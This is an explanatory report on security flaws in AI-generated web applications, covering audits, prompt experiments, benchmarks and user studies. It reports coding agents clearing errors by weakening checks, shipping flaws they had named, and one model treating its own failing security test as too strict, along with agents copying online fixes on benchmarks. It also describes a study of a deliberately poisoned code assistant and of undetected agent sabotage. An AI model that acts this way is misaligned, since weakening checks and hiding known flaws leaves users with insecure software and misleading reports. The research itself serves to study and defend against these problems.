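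The researchers looked for the signature that many coding agents add to their changes, such as a line naming Claude as co-author, to decide who had written each change. When there was no signature, they judged by style, because agents tend to describe their changes in unusual detail, with neat bullet lists and emoji. They picked 200 applications at random from the 984 web applications running at a public address.

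Two AI auditors, one of them Claude Code, then each examined every application twice, with a different set of security instructions each time. These four audits per application produced 11,150 reports, or about 56 for each application. Many described the same flaw in different words or were about something harmless. An AI model merged the duplicates and removed the trivial reports. Another agent checked whether a visitor's input could reach the weak point and tried to confirm the flaw with a harmless request to the live site. Finally, two of the researchers examined each remaining case and kept it only if both thought an attacker could exploit it.

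This left 1,186 vulnerabilities, 65.8% of which the researchers rated Critical or High. Of the applications, 91% had at least one vulnerability, 64% had broken access control and 54% had injection vulnerabilities.

The injection figure is surprising because coding agents do well at avoiding injection flaws in tests. Speakers at AppSec Day Israel (2026) reported finding no exploitable cases of the two best-known kinds of injection in a set of applications that agents had built for a trial. Those applications were new, whereas people had been extending and repairing most of the projects that Deng and colleagues audited. Some of the difference may also come from how each team defined "exploitable".

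The audit could have missed vulnerabilities or reported false ones. Claude Code had often written the applications it was checking, so it might have overlooked the kinds of mistakes it tends to make. Deng and colleagues compared their method with human analysis and with a set of known vulnerabilities, and concluded that it was unlikely to miss many. The human reviewers may also have approved false alarms. In an earlier version of the paper, the two researchers rejected only 42 of the 1,513 candidates that reached them. Either the AI had already removed nearly all the false alarms, or the researchers tended to accept its reasoning.

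The earlier version set the threshold for AI authorship at 85% and reported 1,471 vulnerabilities across 200 applications, 90% of which had at least one. That share hardly changed between versions, but the share of flaws rated Critical or High fell from 77% to 66%, and the share of applications with broken access control fell from 75.5% to 64%. The finding that about nine in ten applications had some exploitable flaw therefore looks robust, but the breakdown by severity and type is rough.

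### Why the flaws were there

Deng and colleagues also tried to work out how each flaw arose by reading the code, its comments and its change history. They arrived at eight failure modes.

| Failure mode | How the flaw arises |
|---|---|
| Incomplete change propagation | The agent adds a protection in one place but not in others that need it |
| Forgotten obligations | The agent writes a temporary shortcut, notes that it needs replacing, and never replaces it |
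| Demo-oriented design | The agent designs for a convincing demonstration, for instance with fake encryption |
| Function-fix side effects | The agent clears an error by weakening the check that produced it |
| Insecure instructions | The user asks for something unsafe and the agent complies |
| Hallucination | The agent relies on a function or guarantee that does not exist |
| Hidden security rules | The agent omits a protection that the request did not mention |
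| User-dependent security | The agent leaves a protective step to the user, who does not take it |

The login page of an application called BoxCostPro asked for an email address and a password, but the database had nowhere to store passwords yet. The coding agent therefore wrote code that logged in anyone with a registered email address, and added a note to check the password later. The check was forgotten, and the application went live without it. Its maker would have discovered the problem only by deliberately typing a wrong password, since logging in with her own would have worked as she expected.

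With forgotten obligations, the agent has often described the flaw in plain English, typically after the word "TODO". Someone who can't read code could search the project for that word and ask the agent to finish the tasks it marks. This wouldn't work for the other failure modes, which usually leave no such note.

In another project, the login service returned an error, and the agent worked around it by adding a second login with the username and password written into the code. An agent could respond to the physiotherapist's empty staff calendar with a similar repair. In the earlier version of the paper, Deng and colleagues attributed 213 of the 1,471 vulnerabilities to such repairs.

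The most common mode was hidden security rules, with 658 vulnerabilities, or 55.5% of the total. These are protections that a professional takes for granted, such as scrambling passwords before storing them, or checking permissions on the server as well as in the browser. One application inserted a response from an outside service into its page without converting it to harmless text. The page looked normal in ordinary use, but an attacker who could influence that response could run code in a visitor's browser.

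An engineer can include a hidden rule in her request, or notice when she reads the code that the rule is missing. A non-programmer can do neither, because she has never heard of the rule. She could still ask in general terms for a secure site. In a later experiment, Deng and colleagues replayed 70 of the flaws to see how much the wording of a request matters.

The 55.5% figure is uncertain because the code and its history rarely record what the maker asked for. If a check is missing and nothing in the project explains why, "hidden security rule" is the natural label, whatever the real cause. The four modes at the bottom of the table, which the researchers group as gaps in knowledge, made up about half of the vulnerabilities in the earlier version and 63.4% in the current one. Part of that increase may reflect how the researchers sorted the cases.

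User-dependent security accounted for far fewer vulnerabilities, 72 (6.1%), about two-thirds of which were rated Critical or High. One application exported its database into backup files. The agent relied on the user to tell Git, the tool that records a project's versions, to leave those files out, as an experienced developer would out of habit. The user instead uploaded everything to a public GitHub repository, including people's names, email addresses and scrambled passwords.

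Here the maker's inexperience is part of the cause. A more experienced programmer would have known the next step needed to keep the code safe, and so would have prevented the leak even without reading the code.

The share could be higher or lower than 6.1% on app builders such as Lovable. Every project in the sample was in a public repository, where uploading the wrong file does the most damage. App builders handle some security tasks for their users, which leaves fewer chances for mistakes, but those users are less likely to know about the tasks that remain.

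### What the sample shows about non-programmers

Deng and colleagues did not select projects by whether their makers could program. A project by a senior engineer who has Claude Code write everything, and who reads each change before accepting it, would pass the 90% test as easily as one by someone who can't read code. The test measures who wrote the code, and a signature in the project's history doesn't show whether anyone reviewed it. Claude Code also began as a command-line tool, and programmers are more used to the command line than non-programmers are. The 91% therefore applies to applications written by AI with an unknown amount of human review.

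Flaws were about equally common in projects with traces of Claude Code and those with traces of Lovable. The ranking of causes was also similar, with a correlation of 0.86. If Lovable's users are less technical on average, which seems likely, then the maker's skill can't have made a huge difference in this sample. But Lovable users who publish their code on GitHub with a written description are probably more technical than most people on the platform.

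All the projects were open-source, and private ones could be better or worse. A professional may have reviewed a company's internal tool, while a hobby project not expected to attract users may have had no review. The researchers also excluded the smallest projects, which tend to have fewer flaws. In the earlier version, projects of up to 2,000 lines had about two vulnerabilities on average, and those of more than 100,000 lines had thirteen. A random sample of all vibe-coded projects would avoid these problems, but according to Redwerk's *Vibe Coding Report 2026* (2026), there is no census of AI-built applications to sample from.

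The projects were also similar to each other. Web applications made up 8,695 of the 9,041 (96%), and most used the same few technologies: the TypeScript language, the React library for building pages, Tailwind CSS for styling and the build tool Vite. Some of this similarity comes from how the researchers searched, since Lovable normally builds with React. Deng and colleagues warn that thousands of applications could inherit the same mistake from a coding agent. The similarity also means that scanning many applications takes little effort.

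The study's most serious gap is the lack of a matching group of applications written by people. The earlier version of the paper instead used OWASP's published figures on how many applications have each kind of flaw. OWASP's figure for broken access control is 3.74%, compared with 75.5% in the audit, which made vibe-coded applications look twenty times worse. The current version lists OWASP's figures for reference only.

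That retreat was sensible because OWASP combines results from many organisations, each of which tested its own selection of software with its own tools, while Deng and colleagues put every application through four audits and then tried to confirm what they found. Such a thorough search would find more flaws in almost any software. Many human-written applications of similar size, age and purpose would probably have at least one exploitable flaw too. Until someone runs the same audits on them, nobody can tell from the 91% how much of the problem is due to AI.

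### Why 10% and 91% don't conflict

Palmer found a badly protected endpoint in about 10% of Lovable projects, while Deng and colleagues found a vulnerability in 91% of theirs. The samples differ, but the rates differ mainly because the two teams were looking for different things.

Palmer's script checked only whether a stranger could get data from the addresses a home page uses. An application passed if it protected that data, even if its password reset was broken or one logged-in customer could read another's orders. Deng and colleagues would have counted either flaw. They also had access to the server code, which visitors never receive. In the earlier version of the paper, that code contained 63% of all vulnerabilities and 83% of the access-control failures.

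Counting more kinds of flaw can also greatly raise the share of applications reported to have "at least one." If ten kinds of flaw each affected 20% of applications, independently of one another, 89% of applications would have at least one. Real flaws cluster in badly made applications, so the increase is smaller in practice.

The scans are the better guide to whether strangers can copy an application's data today without logging in. Their results range from about 10% in Palmer's scan to about a fifth in the Handelsblatt analysis. The 91% figure is more relevant to deciding whether to pay for a review, since it suggests that a competent reviewer would almost always find something that needs fixing.

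### Two statistics with the wrong source

Many articles say that 91.5% of vibe-coded applications are vulnerable, but they disagree about who found this. *Forget the 45%. The Number That Matters Is Eight*, published by the security company Secure.com, credits a firm called GuardMint. It says GuardMint examined "more than two hundred" applications in early 2026 and found flaws in 183. That comes to 91.5% only if GuardMint examined exactly 200. rentierdigital's *Your Vibe-Coded App Is Leaking Data Right Now* gives the total as 200, but its source for the audit is Secure.com.

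*91.5 Percent of Vibe-Coded Apps Have Vulnerabilities* (Wondrasek, 2026) credits the figure to a different firm, Kingbird Solutions, and says it covers only flaws related to AI hallucination. *Vibe Coding Security*, a checklist by boxed-dev, attributes the figure to Escape's scan of 5,600 applications and upgrades the flaws to critical.

Escape's results rule out the claim that 91.5% of its 5,600 applications had a critical vulnerability. That would require at least 5,124 critical vulnerabilities, and Escape reported just over 2,000 vulnerabilities of all kinds. The figure may instead come from a security firm's internal audit of about 200 applications. Wondrasek acknowledges that the firm has not published how it chose them, but he argues that other studies with similar findings make the result credible.

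The academic audit's 91% is close to the firm's figure only by coincidence, because the two measured different things. Deng and colleagues attributed just 13 of the 1,186 vulnerabilities they found to hallucination, so at most 13 of their 200 applications (6.5%) had such a flaw. Wondrasek uses the word more broadly, for any code that rests on a false belief about security, which would raise that share. That definition is so elastic that the firm's figure means little unless the firm shows how it classified each case.

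The other claim is that none of the 5,600 applications Escape scanned had protection against cross-site request forgery (CSRF). In this attack, a malicious website makes a visitor's browser send a request, such as one to change her email address, to another site where she is logged in. Escape doesn't mention CSRF in its account of the scan.

The claim almost certainly comes from a much smaller test by the security firm Tenzai, which SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested* covered. Tenzai had five coding agents build three applications each, and *Forget the 45%. The Number That Matters Is Eight* reports that none of the fifteen had CSRF protection. The blog xhack-net traces the test to "Bad Vibes", a January 2026 post by Tenzai's Ori David. Somebody seems to have attached Tenzai's finding to Escape's larger sample, but the evidence supports it only for the fifteen test applications.

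Andrei's *I Scanned 100 Vibe-Coded Apps for Security. I Found 318 Vulnerabilities* gives a larger count, but it isn't reliable because two of its figures contradict each other. He reports that 70% of 100 public repositories lacked CSRF protection, which he rates as critical, but that only 58% had any critical vulnerability.

Applications of this kind often don't need a CSRF defence. A CSRF attack works when the browser automatically attaches proof of the visitor's login, as it does with cookies. In the usual Supabase setup, the application's own code adds the login token to each request, and another website can't make the browser do that.

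## Experiments on what makes generated applications insecure

Researchers have had coding agents do the same job many times while changing one condition: the model, the wording of the request, or the tool that gives the model its instructions and runs its commands. These experiments can show whether a better model or a differently worded request would have avoided flaws, which an audit of finished applications can't.

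### Replaying 70 old flaws

From their audit, Deng and colleagues randomly picked 70 flaws that they could restage, covering every failure mode except hallucination. For each flaw, they restored the project to its state just before the flaw appeared, asked an agent for the same feature again, and checked by hand whether the same or a similar flaw came back.

In the baseline configuration, the agent used GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle of three OpenAI models, with standard tool settings and a short request like one a non-expert might write. The other seven configurations each changed one thing. The researchers tested each flaw three times in every configuration, for a total of 1,680 runs.

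| Configuration | Change from the baseline | Runs in which the flaw came back (of 210) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production prompt | Request adds that the code should be ready for production | 23 | 11.0% |
| Hardened tool | Agent also has a "skill", a file of security instructions | 25 | 11.9% |
| Polished prompt | Request adds that the code should be well structured | 48 | 22.9% |
| Self-check prompt | Request adds that the agent should review its changes | 50 | 23.8% |
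| Baseline | None | 54 | 25.7% |
| Stronger model | GPT-5.6 Sol | 55 | 26.2% |
| Weaker model | GPT-5.6 Luna | 83 | 39.5% |
| Professional prompt | Request gives detailed technical instructions | 96 | 45.7% |

The differences of 14 points or more are probably real, but the polished and self-check prompts beat the baseline by only six and four runs, which could easily be chance. In 22% of the combinations of flaw and configuration, the three identical runs did not all give the same result. Two people could type the same request into the same tool, and only one might get a safe application.

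The baseline figure of 25.7% is not the share of applications that are insecure. The 70 features were probably harder than average, because agents had already got all of them wrong once. On the other hand, a run counted as safe if the old flaw did not recur, even if the agent introduced a new one.

The sample also contains a smaller share of hidden security rules than the audit did, but this difference has little effect on the results. Weighting them by the audit's mix of failure modes gives about 25% for the baseline, 8% for the production prompt and 42% for the professional prompt.

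The hardened tool is more like a better prompt than its name suggests, because a skill is also text that the model reads. It did not help with every kind of flaw. Agents left temporary shortcuts in place in 6 of 21 runs both with and without the skill, while the production prompt reduced this to 3. Deng and colleagues changed only one factor at a time, so they did not test whether combining the skill with the production prompt would work better than either alone.

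### Why detailed instructions did worse

The professional prompt, worded like an engineer's request, produced nearly twice as many flaws as the short one, and the rate rose in all seven failure modes. After reading the records of the agents' work, Deng and colleagues concluded that detailed instructions made the agents follow the request more literally and left them less room to use their own judgement about security.

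Suppose the physiotherapist asks a chatbot for a technical specification and pastes it into her app builder. The specification calls for a page that loads all the bookings and then shows each patient her own. An agent that follows this literally will send everyone's bookings to every patient's browser. If the physiotherapist had written only that patients should see their own bookings, the agent could have filtered them in the database.

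A second explanation is possible, and the experiment can't distinguish it from the first. The researchers wrote each prompt to recreate a feature that an agent had originally built insecurely, so a more detailed description could include more of the insecure design, even if it never mentioned the flaw.

Either way, the result doesn't show that expertise is harmful, because the researchers kept the security requirement out of every prompt. A real engineer would often include one, for example by stating who may read each table. A non-programmer who copies someone else's specification is likely to get technical detail without security requirements. Deng and colleagues advise users not to supply technical details they don't fully understand.

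### Adding a list of security requirements

A user could also state security requirements in the prompt. *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (Andročec, August 2026) reported on six small web applications, including a blog, a shop and an admin dashboard. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, built each one twice, from prompts that were identical except that one ended with a list of general security requirements.

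Andročec tested the twelve programs with automatic scanners and by hand. He confirmed 51 findings in the versions without the requirements and 24 in the versions with them. In all six pairs, the version with the requirements had fewer findings. The versions without them had two Critical and eleven High findings, while the versions with them had none at either level. In the task manager, for instance, the agent had hardcoded the secret used to sign login tokens, so an attacker who knew it could forge a token for any user. Andročec confirmed by hand that this attack was possible, which the scanners had not shown.

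The study was small, with one run per version, and Andročec judged the findings alone. He also based both the requirements and the choice of applications on OWASP's Top Ten, so the prompt covered the kinds of weakness the applications were most likely to have.

Andročec (2026) followed up in November with a much larger study, *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*. He had two agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, build applications from 100 specifications, which ranged from a page that greets a visitor by name to platforms with several user roles. Each agent built every application once with a paragraph of security requirements and once without, which made 400 applications. Andročec fixed the specifications in advance, left the generated code unedited and ran the same scanners on every application.

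The paragraph reduced the number of findings per application by about 35% (95% confidence interval 29% to 40%). The two agents had almost the same number of findings, and the paragraph helped both by a similar amount. It seemed to help less with complex applications, removing 26% to 30% of findings, compared with 37% to 41% in simpler ones. The evidence for this difference is weak.

Unlike in the August study, Andročec did not confirm that anyone could exploit the flaws. Just over half of the findings came from a scan that only observes a site's normal responses, and much of the improvement was in security headers and cookie settings. These scanners also have no information about who should be allowed to read a booking. The 35% is therefore good evidence that a security paragraph improves routine settings, but weak evidence that it prevents missing access rules. The August study is more relevant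 to access rules because it included manual tests, but it had only six pairs.

The November study also overturned one of the August results. With the security paragraph, high-severity findings rose from 301 to 398. High-severity findings in the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54, but warnings about known vulnerabilities in outside packages rose from 198 to 344.

The agents had installed more packages to meet the requirements, raising the average from about three to more than six per application. Some were unnecessary. The paragraph asked for hashed passwords and secure session cookies, so agents often installed login packages even in applications that had no users to log in. Among JavaScript applications of this kind, 95% had a login or session package with the paragraph, compared with 45% without it.

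The increase in warnings overstates the danger. The number of warnings per package did not rise, and the additional ones came from three packages that bring in other vulnerable packages to help with installation. Visitors to the finished site often couldn't reach those vulnerable packages. Twelve of the applications built with the paragraph used only alternatives that don't need the installation tools, and they had no high-severity package warnings. The 67 that used at least one package needing those tools had about five warnings each. Andročec therefore suggests naming the packages in the prompt. A non-programmer wouldn't know which ones to name, but an app builder could add the names to its own instructions.

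### Benchmarks that test function and security together

The benchmarks discussed here compare models on a fixed set of programming tasks that don't mention security. After an agent completes a task, researchers run two sets of tests that the agent can't see. Functional tests check that the program works, and security tests check for weaknesses, often by attacking the running program.

The latest results come from *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which made three tasks from each of 150 real vulnerabilities. The agent had to fill in the missing functions, rewrite whole files or rebuild a larger part of the project. The researchers then gave four of the models the same tasks with one added sentence asking for secure code free of plausible vulnerabilities.

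| Model | Code works | Works and is secure | Works and is secure, with the added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 19.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | not tested |

Earlier benchmarks found a similar gap with older models. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, a set of 186 features to add to existing Python projects. The best agent, running Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote working code for 57% of them and secure working code for 11.8%. *SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 105 tasks in C and C++, and the best agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote correct and secure code for 23.8% of them. The security flaws in its tasks are memory-handling errors,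 which web applications written in JavaScript or Python seldom have.

These scores don't show that AI writes less secure code than people do. For SusVibes, SecureVibeBench and the new benchmark, the researchers chose places where a real project had contained a vulnerability, usually one written by a human programmer, so the original code would fail the security tests every time. Wu and colleagues also favoured the hardest of the public cases, so a score of 25% doesn't mean that three-quarters of ordinary generated code is insecure.

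Another problem with public code is that a model may have seen it in training. Security experts who examined 20 failed attempts by each model found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability. These models might do better on a new booking site, which has no original to copy. Public code can also inflate agents' scores, because they can look up the original repair online. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecureVibe*, noticed that agents working on SusVibes often did this, and blocked them from doing so.

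BaxBench is closer to the physiotherapist's case because the agent builds the server side of a web application from scratch. According to Andročec, attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs when the benchmark appeared in 2025. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports better results for an agent on 28 BaxBench scenarios. When security wasn't mentioned, 16 of the agent's 23 working programs (70%) withstood the attacks in one web framework and 18 of 24 (75%) in another.

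The same experiment shows why function and security need to be measured together. When the researchers gave the agent relevant security requirements, the secure share of working programs rose to 83% and 84%. But fewer programs worked, so the number that were both working and secure fell from 16 to 15 and from 18 to 16. With only 28 scenarios, these declines could be due to chance, but there was no sign of a net gain. In a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues, hints about the likely vulnerability similarly reduced the share of working solutions by about 7 percentage points.

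The single sentence that Wu and colleagues added did much better. It nearly doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's score and reduced the share of its code that worked by only 1.5 points. The difference may be because the models were stronger, the tasks were different, or a general request leaves the agent more freedom than a specific requirement.

### Knowledge that agents have but don't use

In the replay experiment, the words "ready for production" reduced the return of hidden-rule flaws from 16 of 66 runs to 4, although they contain no information about security. The model must therefore have been able to apply most of those rules already but did not do so when the request was short. The effect of the added sentence in the benchmark supports the same conclusion for three of the four models that received it.

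Deng and colleagues read the records of the 434 runs in which the flaw came back and found that in 90 of them (20.7%), the agent had named the risk but shipped the flaw anyway. It often left a warning, a code comment or a recommendation instead of fixing the flaw. An engineer who reads such a comment can make the repair, but a non-programmer may never open the file, and would have to notice a warning in the chat among the reports that everything works.

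Wu and colleagues saw a related pattern in Kimi-K3. When one of its own tests revealed a security problem, the model sometimes treated the test as too strict and left the code unchanged.

In the other 344 failed runs, the agent never explicitly acknowledged the risk. More planning might have helped in some of them. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-5.6 Sol with Qwen 3.5 35B, a weaker model, on SusVibes tasks for which both wrote working code. The weaker model was less than half as likely to plan and test effectively for the relevant risk.

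That comparison doesn't prove that planning makes code safer, since a stronger model may be better at both planning and writing secure code. Wang and colleagues therefore trained the weaker model on examples that included security planning and testing. On web applications built from scratch, the share of its solutions that worked and were secure rose from 18.5% to 32.2%. A similar number of examples without the planning and testing raised it only to 24.1%. On features added to existing projects, the same training didn't help (13.3% before and 12.7% after), though further training brought a small gain. Planning and testing therefore seem to explain part of the stronger model's advantage, at least for new applications.

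Some security decisions depend on facts the agent doesn't have. In the main runs of Wu and colleagues' benchmark, the models secured 34% of tasks about memory errors, where the right check is usually obvious from the code. They secured 18% of tasks about access control and fewer than 1% of tasks about which information a program should withhold. Asking for secure code barely helped with withholding information, because the request still didn't specify which information was private.

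One task involved a program that fetches a file from an address supplied by the user. All six models wrote code that would also read files from the server's own disk, including its list of user accounts. The task did not specify which files were off limits.

The researchers turned off the agents' ability to ask questions so that no human would influence the results. These benchmarks therefore don't measure how much an agent could gain by asking. A real user could supply the missing fact, even if she can't program. The physiotherapist can't write a database rule, but she could say who should see the bookings.

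### Whether stronger models solve the problem

In the replay experiment, the flaw appeared in 39.5% of runs with GPT-5.6 Luna and 25.7% with the stronger Terra. Moving from Terra to Sol, which is stronger still, made no difference. Deng and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable models bring diminishing returns for security, but three models from one company are too few to establish a trend.

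Wu and colleagues found that the best model was both functional and secure on 25.1% of tasks and the worst on 16.4%. That gap is smaller than the difference the one-sentence reminder made for GPT-5.6 Sol alone. But the models didn't all fail on the same tasks. For 44% of the tasks, at least one of the six models produced a working, secure solution, so a second model reviewing the first one's work might catch some of its mistakes.

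Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, concluded that the risk depends on the task, not the model. They had ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each write three scripts for office work and found similar numbers of flaws in each model's scripts. But they had told an AI reviewer to list at most five flaws per script, and it listed five for each of the nine, so the limit would have hidden any larger difference between the models.

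Since these experiments, OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models, which may well do better, but many non-programmers won't be using them. Replit's default on its main paid plans, for instance, is GPT-5.6 Luna, the weakest of the three models in the replay. Automatic switching to another model may not help, because a missing access rule doesn't make a task look hard. Deng and colleagues tried the production prompt and the security skill only with Terra, so nobody has tested whether either would make up for using Luna.

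### From one request to a whole project

In all these experiments, researchers wrote or supervised the requests. The "non-expert" prompt in the replay is the researchers' imitation of a non-programmer's request. A real non-programmer might say more about her customers, leave out something essential or change her mind halfway through. Both Andročec and Wu et al. used the general coding agents Claude Code and Codex, not an app builder such as Lovable. The same short prompt may produce safer code in Lovable than in one of these agents if the instructions that Lovable adds cover security.

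A real project also takes many requests. Nearly two-thirds of the projects that Deng and colleagues collected had at least 25 sets of saved changes in their history. If each of 25 changes independently had a 3% chance of introducing a flaw, more than half of such projects would end up with at least one. Small risks per request could therefore help explain why the audit found a vulnerability in 91% of applications.

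Later requests may be riskier than the first. In the baseline replays, flaws that an agent had introduced while fixing an error came back most often, in 13 of 27 runs. Andročec cites an experiment by Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) in which critical vulnerabilities increased by 37.6% after five rounds of AI-assisted refinement. He and the benchmark researchers gave an agent one request and tested what it produced, so they couldn't observe security getting worse over later requests.

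The researchers also tested the programs in environments they had set up themselves. Andročec, for example, ran every application in a neutral container with no added protection, which made the comparison fair but left out the hosting platform. An unsafe platform default, or a database rule that the maker changes later, would not affect the scores in these experiments.

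## Studies of whether people catch insecure code

The argument that non-programmers pose a special risk assumes that programmers would catch the insecure code. If programmers rarely catch it either, being unable to read code adds less risk than it seems to.

To catch a flaw, a person has to be looking for it and be able to recognise it. When researchers ask people to find flaws, they test only whether people can recognise them. If the researchers never mention security, they also test whether people look for flaws, which is closer to ordinary work.

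### Thirty professionals with a poisoned assistant

Lee and colleagues (2023) ran the most informative experiment, described in *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*. They recruited 30 professional developers from three companies, with an average of ten years' programming experience, and gave each of them three small Python tasks. Ten developers had a code-generation tool, which writes a snippet from a request in English. Ten had a completion tool, which suggests how to finish the code a developer is typing. The other ten had no AI tool. Each group included four people who worked in cybersecurity.

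The researchers had poisoned the model behind both tools so that it would suggest insecure code for these tasks. They didn't tell the developers about the poisoning or that the study was about security. They asked the developers to imagine building a real application that would store people's social security numbers.

The first task was to encrypt those numbers, and the model's suggested code had two flaws. It contained a fixed key, so anyone who obtained the code could decrypt the numbers. It also used ECB, an encryption mode that reveals patterns because it encrypts identical blocks of text identically. The second task was to fetch the students taking a given subject from a database. The suggested code inserted the user's text directly into the database query, so a visitor could type a fragment of database code instead of a subject and get the whole table (SQL injection). The last task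 was to look up a website's internet address by running a system command. The suggested code included the setting `shell=True`, which can let a visitor add their own command (command injection).

The table shows how many developers, out of ten unless stated, had each flaw in their finished code. The number in brackets is how many of them got the flaw from the planted suggestion.

| Flaw | Code-generation tool | Completion tool | No AI tool |
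|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 10 (9) | 8 (4) | 4 of 9 |
| Weak encryption mode | 8 (8) | 3 (3) | 1 of 9 |
| SQL injection | 9 (9) | 8 (3) | 9 |
| Command injection | 7 (7) | 5 (3) | 2 |

With the code-generation tool, 70% to 90% of the developers accepted the planted code, depending on the flaw. With the completion tool, 30% to 40% did, but the rest hadn't necessarily caught it. Many of them pasted in a complete example from the web, so the tool made no suggestion. Others had already read an example and knew what they meant to type, so they ignored the tool.

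One developer in the completion group, a security specialist, had chosen a secure encryption mode and then ran into an unrelated error. While he was trying to fix the error, the tool suggested ECB, an insecure mode, and he accepted it without question. Deng and colleagues also found in their audit that agents often cleared an error by weakening a protection.

In the group without an AI tool, little of the security came from vigilance. Nine of its ten developers wrote a database query open to injection, so the planted suggestion could hardly have made the result worse. The tenth made the query safe by accident while removing errors. On the other tasks, this group did much better than the code-generation group, mainly because its sources were good. The encryption library's official documentation recommended a secure mode. Python's default setting for running commands is also safe, and eight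 developers avoided command injection without ever considering the setting.

Every AI tool in the study was poisoned, so the difference between the code-generation group and the group without a tool combines the effect of the poisoning with the effect of having an assistant at all.

The developers in the code-generation group typically wrote a short request, skimmed the answer and focused on whether its logic was right. Four of the ten were not confident that they understood their code. These four professionals pasted it in, checked that it did what the task required and submitted it, which was in effect vibe coding two years before the term existed. All ten rated the website lookup "very easy".

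The ten developers in this group each had four chances to reject a planted flaw, and they accepted it in 33 of the 40 cases. Developers took the suggested code and repaired the security problem in only three of the other seven. In another case, a developer did the website lookup without the tool because she thought its suggestion would stop her considering other solutions. The remaining three were suggestions that one developer turned down because he wasn't sure the tool worked, and he then hard-coded an encryption key himself.

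One of those three repairs was also incomplete. The developer tried to stop command injection by rejecting website names that contained either of two special characters. On most servers, an attacker could still have added a command with a semicolon. The researchers counted this code as secure, so the true failure rate for command injection was probably 80%.

### What security expertise changed

Oh and colleagues expected the security specialists to do better, but overall they didn't. The published results for each developer allow a comparison across all four flaws.

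| Tool | Planted flaws accepted by specialists | Planted flaws accepted by other developers |
|---|---|---|
| Code generation | 11 of 16 (69%) | 22 of 24 (92%) |
| Completion | 9 of 16 (56%) | 4 of 24 (17%) |
| Both | 20 of 32 (63%) | 26 of 48 (54%) |

Specialists seem to have been somewhat better than other developers at avoiding insecure code from the code-generation tool, but that result depends on two people. They did worse with the completion tool, perhaps because the other developers relied more on examples from the web, which happened to be secure. None of the eight specialists with an AI tool used a secure encryption key.

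Interviews afterwards showed that most of the specialists knew about the kinds of weakness involved, and some had sensed that the tasks were about security. They said they had concentrated on making the program work because time was short. Many also didn't know the details of secure encryption, since a person can work in cybersecurity for years without choosing an encryption mode. Years of programming experience made no statistically significant difference either.

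The same researchers tested recognition separately, in an online survey of 238 people, about 90% of whom were students. They showed each person two short pieces of code and asked which lines were vulnerable. Of the respondents, 41.2% found the key-management flaw in one piece and 18.5% found the encryption flaw in the other. Only 8.4% found both, about what one would expect if finding one flaw were unrelated to finding the other. Most people therefore lacked the knowledge to recognise at least one of the flaws, even when told to look.

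The laboratory study has large margins of error. With ten people in a group, a result of eight out of ten is compatible with a true rate of about 45% to 97%. The developers were also doing invented tasks under time pressure, often in a language that wasn't their main one, and might have taken more care over their own product.

The AI model is also old. CodeGen, a small open model from 2022, returned a snippet that a developer could read in under a minute. A coding agent in 2026 may change dozens of files in response to one request. The planted flaw would then be a much smaller part of what the developer had to read, so a quick look would probably catch it less often.

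Newer AI tools don't seem to have made people more watchful. In *Coding With "Enemy"* (2026), 94% of more than 100 participants failed to detect sabotage by the AI agent they were working with.

### Earlier experiments with ordinary assistants

Two earlier experiments with unpoisoned assistants appear to conflict. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) gave 47 people, mostly students, five programming tasks. The 33 who had an AI assistant wrote secure answers less often on four of the tasks. On the encryption task, 21% of their answers were secure, compared with 43% for those without an assistant. When the researchers pooled the tasks and adjusted for experience and training, the overall difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056).

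The people with an assistant were also more likely to believe their answers were secure. On the database task, people without security experience copied 25% of the assistant's outputs into their answers, compared with 7% for people with security experience. The two groups copied at about the same rate on two other tasks.

*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) compared 58 students who wrote a shopping-list program in C, some with an AI assistant and some without, and found that the assistant did little harm to security. Students with the assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than the others. In the assisted group, students wrote 63% of the bugs themselves, and 36% came from suggestions they had accepted.

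The choice of programming language may explain why these results differ. The only task on which Perry and colleagues found no clear harm was also the only one in C. In a 2026 reflection, *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?*, Sandoval points out that programmers make many mistakes in C with or without help, which could hide an assistant's effect. He adds that the answer "could flip" for the server side of a web application, where injection and login flaws are the main problem. Nearly all vibe-coded applications are of that kind, so the study by Perry and colleagues is the better guide to them, although its assistant is just as out of date.

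Sandoval's students also had a completion tool, but they wrote much of the program themselves. A vibe coder writes none of the code, so the program has no human-written part that the AI could leave unaffected.

### Distrust without checking

A common explanation for these failures is that people trust AI-generated code too much. Perry and colleagues found some support for this. Participants who gave insecure answers tended to trust the assistant more than those who gave secure ones. But later studies show that people who distrust the code accept it too.

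Park, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Aware but Unprepared*, gave a poisoned assistant to 61 undergraduates in a security class, 51 of whom had already completed a security course. The two tasks, encryption and running a system command, were similar to those in the professional study, and the instructions didn't mention security. Of the 61 students, 58 submitted code with the planted weakness for the encryption task and 60 did for the system command task.

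Before the experiment, 31 of the students had said they distrusted the security of AI-generated code, but 28 of them still submitted the weak encryption. The only three students who avoided it were all from this group, so distrust may help a little. However, two of the three never had to detect the weak code, because they had named a secure encryption mode in their requests and the model used it. The third received the planted code and replaced it, and was also the only student to remove the dangerous setting in the other job.

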